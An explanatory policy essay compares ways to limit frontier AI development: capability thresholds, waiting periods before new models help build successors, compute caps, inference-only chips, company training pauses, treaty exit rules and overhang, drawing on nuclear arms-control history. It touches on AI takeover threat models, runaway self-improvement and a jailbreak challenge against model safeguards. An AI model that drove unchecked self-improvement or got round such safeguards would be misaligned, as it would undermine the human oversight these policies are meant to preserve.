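Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it also misses the gains from longer reasoning. A reasoning model gets better answers by first writing out its working, which doesn't improve its perplexity. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it would have allowed most of that progress.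 Pachocki lists this weakness himself, and it is a strong reason to test finished systems too.

It would also be hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. It cannot reach zero, since part of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Pachocki expects small reductions near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so later limits would have to be closer together.

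Amodei wants the law to set capability thresholds. Mynavi News reports that under his plan the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain capability without safety and security to match. Officials would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Lifland and colleagues warn that rules based on risk assessments hold up less well under a malicious or incompetent government, because the assessments are subjective.

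### Use of new models in AI research

Amodei thinks of recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. He wants to separate the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this proposal in full.

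Anthropic's own trial is voluntary and lasts 14 days for each model. According to Mynavi News, it covers models that advance the state of the art and starts when training ends. The company can still use the new model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Human researchers get time to study the model's properties, and older models can still help with all kinds of research. Both the trial and the proposed law restrict only one use of a model, so a company could presumably sell it to customers in the meantime.

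How much a waiting period slows AI development depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. If each generation takes six months and all capability work stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by half. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, 14 days would add nearly half and 90 days would make the cycle four times as long. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most about four generations a year, each helping to build the next, however good the models became. A waiting period would therefore slow a runaway feedback loop much more than it would slow development today.

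In practice, capability work would continue during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimates for Anthropic's trial are well below the 84 days Häggström calculated, partly because he added up the waits as if each one delayed everything.

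A company trying to evade the rule could release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last. It could use a model for research shortly before training officially ended. It could also describe a project as safety research when the results would make models more capable. The agency would need definitions that cover these cases, which is hard to do well.

Some researchers would instead limit the compute used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute this way, and propose a cap of 15%. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would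 use it to put a more durable policy in place.

Cutting research compute by three-quarters would gain only a year. One reason is that, as ChinaTalk notes, each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed, so losing a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect. A cap on the share also lets the absolute amount grow. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would match the original 64% after about two years. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research crisply. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

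### Production of training-capable chips

If an agreement limits training but lets the stock of chips grow, it becomes more fragile with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a verified pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, and finds that the later a country secretly resumed work, the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier. If each country's computing power doubled every year, for example, it would have 32 times as much after five years, and a training run that used to take six months would take about six days.

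In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed preventing this with what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them summarise the proposal in Mint. Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models, and factories would make inference-only chips instead. States would find and register existing training-capable chips, then phase them out as the new ones became available. Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would have to verify that nobody was using them for training.

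An inference-only chip is possible because training requires operations that running a model does not. To run a model, a chip passes data forward through fixed weights. To train one, it must also store intermediate results, use them to work backwards from the error and compute how much each weight contributed to it, and then update the weights. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only approved models.

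The most restrictive version is a chip with one model's weights built into its wiring. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that puts the weights in the upper metal layers, so that chips can share the expensive layers underneath. This reduces the cost of photomasks, the stencils for printing a chip, by 86.5% for the first version and by 92.3% for an update that changes only the weights. These figures come from a computer layout, not a manufactured chip. Chips for a single model have had limited commercial appeal because new models replace old ones quickly, but a pause on new models would make these chips more attractive.

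The paper estimates that the pause could last about ten years, or longer if training efficiency improves slowly. The main reason for confidence is that the chip supply chain is concentrated. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Frontier training is also hard to hide. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author, thinks that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and says that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China. The ten-year estimate assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is doing so. Fithian thinks the pause would be much harder to impose on a superpower that refused.

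People could keep using approved models, and the proposal includes internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Progress could continue through better tools and longer reasoning, as it could under a compute cap. Reinforcement learning might also remain possible, because flexible inference chips could generate the model's attempts at tasks while a smaller number of old chips updated its weights. Chips with the weights built in could not be used this way, because the weights change with every update.

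The paper acknowledges that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that the companies that own today's best models could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a rival. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks became more serious.

### Starting or continuing particular runs

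The other four limits are mostly proposals, but companies have already delayed or interrupted their own training runs. These decisions took effect immediately because no one else had to agree.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours reports that it used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. OpenAI says it suspended reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. These measures applied only to reinforcement learning, so pretraining and customers' use of existing models could continue. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause allowed time for tests, but OpenAI had not made the release conditional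 on passing them.

The September pause was broader, and OpenAI says it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. According to its announcement at the time, the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference in which those models used tools. Agents need tools to do AI research, so the pause would have interrupted automated research as well as training. Less capable models could keep running. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which it would judge for itself.

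Anthropic, by contrast, acted before its run had started, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models customers already use. Small-scale research and development also continues, according to Mynavi News, and the company will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough in January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

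In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run can start in January with better methods than in November. In the toy model, at a rate of 0.2 a year, a delay of two or three days cuts the chance of being unready by 0.1% to 0.2%, compared with about 2% for a true delay of six weeks.

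However, the postponement may improve security more than it delays the model. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, so it makes sense for Anthropic to finish the restricted clusters before training it. The security benefit depends on what the company gets done before January, and it would remain even if the postponement barely delayed the model and made it no less capable.

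### The limits compared

The table separates the companies' own actions from the proposals, because their duration and the people in charge differ.

| Object limited | Who decides | Duration | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per run, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | Existing models, approved runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run up to 10²² FLOP |
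| Capability, in OpenAI's proposal | Not settled; OpenAI wants standards shared by developers | At each threshold, until safeguards are sufficient | Training below the threshold; longer reasoning, unless other tests cover it |
| Use of new models in AI research, in Anthropic's trial | Anthropic | 14 days per model | Safety and security research with the new model, and all research with older ones |
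| Use of new models in AI research, in Amodei's proposed law | Legislators, then an agency that can lengthen the wait | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Uses that do not improve future frontier models |
| Production of training-capable chips | The United States and China, ideally with other states | About ten years | Inference on approved models and declared research |
| OpenAI's runs in August | OpenAI | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest planned run | Pretraining and customers' use of existing models |
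| OpenAI's most capable models in September | OpenAI | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Work with less capable models |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Small-scale research and use of current models |

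## Stages, expiry dates and ways out

How a limit ends affects who will accept it and how much danger remains afterward. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends automatically, while the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date and could last for decades.

A limit is staged if its parties divide it into steps and state in advance the conditions for tightening, keeping or lifting it at each step. It is reversible if they can end it without lasting loss, through expiry, review or withdrawal. A limit can have either property without the other. For example, a compute cap that falls tenfold every year under a treaty that nobody may leave is staged but hard to reverse, while a six-week pause is easy to reverse but has only one stage.

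Stages can loosen a limit as well as tighten it. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results. The share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities instead, and rise to perhaps 25% once it was producing safety progress. They also suggest capping the risk each company may create, and say the United States could relax the cap if China accelerated. This possibility might give China a reason to hold back, but relaxing the cap would also let American companies take bigger risks when the race was most intense.

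### Four ways a limit can end

The parties can lift a limit by agreement, let it expire on a set date, end it when developers meet a safety condition, or withdraw from it individually.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, even if it has no clause allowing this. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot withdraw on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. There is a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks it might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators would surely discuss that danger beforehand, which would make it hard to call unforeseen.

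If a cap has an expiry date and the United States and China must both agree to renew it, either can end it by refusing. Without an expiry date, if both must agree to lift the cap, either can keep it in force.

A safety condition makes the end of a limit depend on the danger rather than on a set date, but someone has to decide whether developers have met it. OpenAI kept that decision for itself when it paused training in September. If a state withdraws, the limit ends only for that state, although its rivals may well follow. A limit can also combine these endings. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, for example, can end no earlier than a set date, and only after the company has also judged its safeguards.

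A review clause requires the parties to meet and reconsider a limit, but does not itself change the limit. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years, though they say the interval may need to be shorter. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run at the same FLOP cap would have 27 times the effective compute by the first conference. Their draft treaty therefore lets a technical body test new models and change the thresholds between conferences, though the treaty's executive council can veto a change.

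Restrictions can also return automatically, which diplomats call snapback. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a snapback provision for United Nations sanctions. In an AI agreement, governments might raise a training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP while inspectors had access to data centres. If a government shut the inspectors out, the old cap would return unless all the parties agreed otherwise. This would stop further large runs, but the models that developers had trained under the higher cap would still exist.

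### Choosing the conditions in advance

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks how an international cap on training compute should end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, and that some states outside the agreement can also build frontier models, though less well. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is damage to a state's reputation. The United States is about seven months ahead of China. The signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect large economic benefits from it. The assumption about fear is generous, since neither Washington nor Beijing has backed a cap.

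The cap would rise in steps. Finke calls a condition for raising it a "relaxation condition" and a condition for ending the agreement a "termination condition". Earlier treaties offer little help with wording these conditions, because none of the arms-control and environmental agreements in Finke's survey includes criteria for ending the agreement completely. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

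The paper grades seven options on four criteria. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, which means that a condition tracks the real danger. Sovereignty comes second and means that governments keep their freedom of action. Verifiability comes third and means that everyone can tell when developers have met the condition. Precedent in earlier treaties has the least weight, and the table leaves it out.

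| Basis for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
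| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's resilience, gets a high grade for accuracy. The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high, because today's models could behave well even if stronger ones would not, and a group that wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

What counts as preparedness depends on the purpose of the agreement. Finke does not give each purpose its own expiry rule, but suggests different evidence for different dangers:

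- For misuse, developers might have to build a capable system that produces no harmful output under determined attack. Finke cites a 2025 experiment by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards. None found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.
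- For rogue AI, developers might have to explain a capable model's outputs with a complete list of concepts that people can understand. Researchers have not agreed on a precise version of this test.
- For social upheaval, such as mass unemployment, each government might have to submit a contingency plan. Officials could check this easily, but a government could submit a plan without being ready to carry it out.

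Finke considers none of these sufficient alone. If a single cap depends on all of them, it will last as long as the slowest takes. Governments could avoid this by setting separate limits. For example, strong protection against misuse might justify wider access to existing models, while the cap on training stayed in place until researchers understood the models better.

Because nobody can yet say what adequate preparedness would require, Finke recommends an agreement that leaves this to be decided later. It would run for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for relaxing the limits on training, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The precedent is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which at first committed its parties mainly to research.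 But Finke would restrict training from the start, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

A signatory could leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider started building one, the signatories could give notice and be free to train larger models by the time it was ready. If construction became faster, the notice period would need to be shorter. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

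The plan is most vulnerable at the end of the fifth year. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every condition the organisation proposed and then refuse an extension. Finke mentions that agreement from some of the signatories might be enough, but a superpower that lost such a vote could still withdraw.

### A sequence without a timetable

Scher and colleagues describe in Appendix C of their 2025 draft how the world might build up to a halt. They call it a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". It has six stages:

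1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching ways to verify an agreement.
2. Officials set up secure communication channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and data centre locations but not the weights or algorithms. They also notify each other before major training runs.
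3. The two governments lead negotiations on a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with controls on chips and research. They test methods for checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, misuse, social disruption and concentration of power.
6. The world applies the solutions and introduces superintelligence safely.

The ban on large training runs begins only at stage four. Stages one and two consist mostly of confidence-building measures, which make rivals more transparent without limiting their capabilities. The scenario also gives no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so it is not yet a staged limit. The draft's plan for registering chips does set deadlines. Authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and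 the remaining covered clusters within about two years.

The missing timetable matters because the ban would get weaker while diplomats prepared it. If the first three stages took two years and algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then do what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues say governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, and slow progress through the early stages could miss that deadline.

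### Why a way out can help

Governments are more likely to sign an agreement that they can leave. Finke expects their views on AI to change faster than their views in most areas of policy, and thinks they will want a plausible exit if that happens. Denying them an exit might not keep them in the agreement, because a government determined to resume training could cheat.

Uncertainty provides a separate argument. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when an action is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. They were writing about the natural environment, where a government can put off flooding a valley but cannot undo the flooding.

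An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI. Suppose that releasing a capability has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 9. If the developer learns from research during that year whether the capability is dangerous, it releases the capability only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the developer learns nothing, it releases the capability anyway, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2. Waiting is therefore better if the developer has more than about a 13% chance of learning from the research whether the capability is dangerous.

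The argument works because a government can raise a cap quickly, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, though people will still know how to build one. Delay also does permanent harm, since some patients will die waiting for a cure and a country may never regain a lead it gave up.

Opponents of early restrictions also want to keep options open. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that cooperation is possible later. Both strategies depend on the evidence arriving before a dangerous capability spreads. If it arrives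 afterwards, officials will be unable to reverse the spread, even if they are ready to regulate. A government that worries about this could adopt a short limit on training and build its regulatory capacity while the limit is in force.

### What an easy exit costs

An exit clause makes a treaty easier to sign but also makes each country's promise less valuable to the others. If China can leave at four months' notice, the United States will keep its chips and researchers ready in case it does. China will reason the same way. The two countries could then keep the agreement for years without becoming any less prepared to race.

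An expiry date creates a similar problem. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse may use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development, and that the renewal decision would give lobbyists a date to organise around. Game theory describes the general problem. If two players know which round of a game is the last, neither can punish cheating in that round because no round follows it. This weakens their reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Governments have other dealings with each other, so their cooperation need not collapse, but the temptation to cheat probably grows as the expiry date approaches.

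The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make leaving very difficult. A state could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The draft also mentions kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, as an option for parties that want more assurance.

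Finke wants a notice period short enough for signatories to leave and stay ahead of an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want one long enough for the remaining members to make the departing state harmless. Under the stricter terms, a government that changed its mind would gain little by leaving, but one that was unsure from the start would have less reason to join. A short fixed term with no early exit may be a better compromise. A government would risk little by signing for a year, and its rivals could rely on the promise throughout.

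### The jump after a freeze

Lifting a limit can be dangerous even if every party keeps to it until the agreed date. Chips and methods may pile up unused while the limit lasts, and developers could apply them all at once when it ends. This build-up is called overhang. Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and overhang is one way that could happen.

Suppose governments freeze frontier training for a year. Meanwhile the largest clusters grow 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. If the first run afterwards takes as long as the last one before the freeze, it can use

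2.5 × 3 = 7.5

times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a faster trend for training compute, of 4 to 5 times a year, with the same threefold gain from algorithms. At those rates the jump would be 12- to 15-fold. Companies could make it larger still by generating training data during the freeze and saving it, a tactic that Lifland and colleagues expect some to try.

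A cap on FLOP per run would leave a smaller overhang than a freeze. Developers could use better algorithms as they discovered them, so the overhang at the end would come only from the 2.5-fold growth in clusters. A freeze might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers learn partly from large training runs.

Without the freeze, developers would have reached 7.5 times the effective compute by the same date, perhaps in two steps of about 2.7-fold each. The first model after the freeze would therefore be no more powerful than the one the world would otherwise have had on that day. But the freeze would eliminate the intermediate model, which might have shown a warning sign while there was still time to act on it.

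How much that loss matters depends on whether capabilities grow smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps, but describes threshold effects as the best reason to expect exceptions. For example, step-by-step reasoning began to improve models' answers only above a certain scale. If a 7.5-fold jump crossed such a threshold, researchers would have had no chance to study a model just below it.

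Overhang can also speed up the research that follows a pause. The economist Li Gan models this for the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. In the scenario of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, this takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. On a suitable scale, the research effort a company accumulates by month t is 2^(t/12) − 1. The company needs 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units to finish. If it pauses for the first 12 months, it finishes at month T, where

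2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83

which gives T ≈ 23. A 12-month pause therefore delays the final milestone by only about five months.

In this model, the pause lowers the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, because the company waits while its model is relatively harmless and then spends less time with dangerous ones. But a 12-month pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. These results rest on the assumption that the danger of an advance depends on its size, not its speed. People who worry about overhang doubt this, and Gan accepts that catching up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

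### Restarting in steps

Governments can reduce the jump by lifting a limit gradually. Suppose that after the one-year freeze they let effective compute rise 2.7-fold at a time and test the new models between steps. If the steps are six months apart, the overhang stays at 7.5-fold, because clusters and algorithms grow as fast as the limit rises. If they are three months apart, developers use up the overhang in a year, but researchers have less time to study each model.

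Gan describes another way to restart, which limits the share of compute that goes into capabilities research. After a year's pause, a company in the model has four times as much compute. If it then spends an eighth of its compute on this research instead of half, it advances exactly as fast as it would have without the pause, but a year later. This frees three-eighths of its compute for safety research or customers. It would be difficult to arrange because every competitor would have to accept the smaller share just when the freeze had ended.

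Governments could also stop the overhang from building up. If they halted the growth of training-capable chips, as the hardwired pause would, the 7.5-fold jump would shrink to threefold. Restricting research on algorithms could shrink it further. But *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that if advanced AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency could greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff, partly because more AI researchers could run at once when it began.

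Controls on chips make a limit harder to reverse, because factories would need time to rebuild the stock of chips after governments agreed to lift the limit. For a one-year freeze, a gradual restart is probably enough. Over five years at the same growth rates, the overhang would reach 7.5⁵, or about 24,000-fold, and steps of 2.7-fold every three months would take another five years to use it up. Even under a FLOP cap like the one Finke considers, the growth in clusters alone would be about 98-fold. Growth might well slow before then, especially if companies could not use the new chips for training, but a five-year limit would probably have to cover chips as well.

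## How rival states reduce a danger step by step

A limit that bound both American and Chinese developers would require their governments to cooperate while each tries to stay ahead of the other. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this with nuclear weapons for decades. They remained enemies and kept their arsenals, but stopped some kinds of nuclear test and limited the numbers of some kinds of missile.

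### Enemies with a common interest

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin explained in *Strategy and Arms Control* why such cooperation is possible. They started from interests that enemies share, while much of the debate at the time was about disarmament, in which states give up their weapons. Neither superpower wanted a war that began by accident, a war more destructive than it had to be, or to spend money on weapons forever. Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if it comes, or makes preparing for it cheaper. States could cooperate in this way without settling their quarrel, which was then mainly about Germany and communism.

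Surprise attack was their central worry. If both sides keep their bombers in the open, whoever strikes first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Each side then has a reason to strike first, if only because it fears the other will. Both become safer if they put missiles in submarines that nobody can find, even though this adds weapons. Arms control in this sense can mean fewer weapons, different weapons or occasionally more of them.

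Schelling and Halperin thought that rival states could sometimes reduce a danger without signing an agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to begin alone. It publicly announces a small step, invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing, and carries out the first step on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything. The step has to be easy to observe and too small to leave the first side defenceless. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side resists that particular move and tries again later.

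President Kennedy did something like this on 10 June 1963, when he announced in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a successful trial of Osgood's method, but the method's effect is hard to isolate, because the governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. An earlier informal halt to testing began in late 1958 and broke down in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and, eight weeks later, exploded the largest bomb ever built.

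Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining fits part of Osgood's strategy, since it is public and the company can withstand the delay. But a rival can't easily confirm it from outside.

This section covers three kinds of agreement. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline, don't limit either side's capabilities. An interim agreement temporarily keeps a situation from getting worse, often through a freeze, while diplomats seek a fuller settlement. A partial ban forbids part of an activity indefinitely.

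### Nuclear tests go underground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best-known partial ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. States could still build as many weapons as they wanted and test underground as often as they liked, provided that no radioactive debris crossed their borders.

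The negotiators had also tried to ban underground tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell a small, distant explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. So the governments banned the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and the treaty has no inspection clause. Each side relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that collected debris. From October 1963, the United States also had satellites built to spot explosions in space.

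The ban did a great deal for public health. The United Nations committee that studies radiation estimates that the average yearly dose from fallout fell from a peak of 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to about 0.005 in 2000, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, and each country conducted about two-thirds of its tests after the treaty. Kennedy had promised his generals a vigorous underground programme in return for their support.

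In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to a second limit, which forbade underground weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. They promised to respect it from 1976, but the treaty came into force only in 1990, largely because of arguments about measurement. Seismologists estimate the yield Y of an explosion, in kilotons, from its magnitude m. The relation depends on the rock. For hard rock at the American site in Nevada and for the main Soviet site, commonly cited fits are

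Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts to between 400 and 500 kilotons. American officials corrected in stages for this difference, but in the 1980s they still accused Moscow of probable violations, and many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped settle the dispute. A limit that states can check only with an uncertain measurement can therefore create distrust even if everyone obeys it.

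The comprehensive ban of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and by 2025 nine of them had not done so or had withdrawn their ratification. Those nine include the United States, China and Russia. Even so, from 1999 through 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. The monitoring network built for the treaty detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

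Historians disagree about what the 1963 treaty was for and whether a better one was possible. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, came to see the failure to ban all tests as a great missed chance. But the two sides were far apart on inspections, and the Senate might have rejected a ban that allowed only two or three inspections. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), Marc Trachtenberg treats the treaty as part of a larger settlement that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

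In July 1963 China's government denounced the treaty as a fraud by three nuclear powers that wanted to preserve their monopoly. China tested its first bomb fifteen months later. It signed the comprehensive test ban in September 1996, less than two months after the last of its 45 tests. This suggests that a state that is behind may refuse limits for decades and then accept them once it has caught up, which could help explain how Chinese officials respond to proposals to limit AI.

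### Launchers capped, warheads uncapped

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. The first was a treaty of unlimited duration that restricted missile defences. The second, the five-year Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Either side could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling if it retired older launchers.

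The launcher figures below come from the agreement's protocol and American counts in 1972, and the warhead figures are US government estimates from the period.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at the freeze | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, 1979 | about 9,200 | about 5,000 |

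Limiting launchers made sense because each side could count them by satellite. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them, and they set up a joint commission to discuss doubts. But a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The agreement didn't limit warheads, accuracy, bombers or cruise missiles.

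American engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. By 1975 the air force had installed 550 missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650 warheads, without adding any launchers. The navy put missiles with about ten warheads each into 496 submarine tubes, for about 5,000 more. The Soviet Union began deploying its own versions in the mid-1970s.

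A calculation with invented numbers shows why this worried strategists. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 leaves its enemy with about 20 missiles and itself with none, so attacking first gains nothing. If each missile carries three, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 67 missiles. Each silo then has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of surviving, so the enemy has about four missiles left and the attacker has 33. Both sides have kept to the cap on launchers, yet the incentive to strike first, which Schelling and Halperin most wanted to remove, has become stronger. In practice, submarines at sea reduced this danger because neither side could find enough of the other's.

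The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both sides kept observing it while they negotiated. A second treaty followed in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for years. They did not sign a treaty that brought large cuts in strategic warheads until 1991. That treaty's last successor, New START, expired in February 2026, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy.

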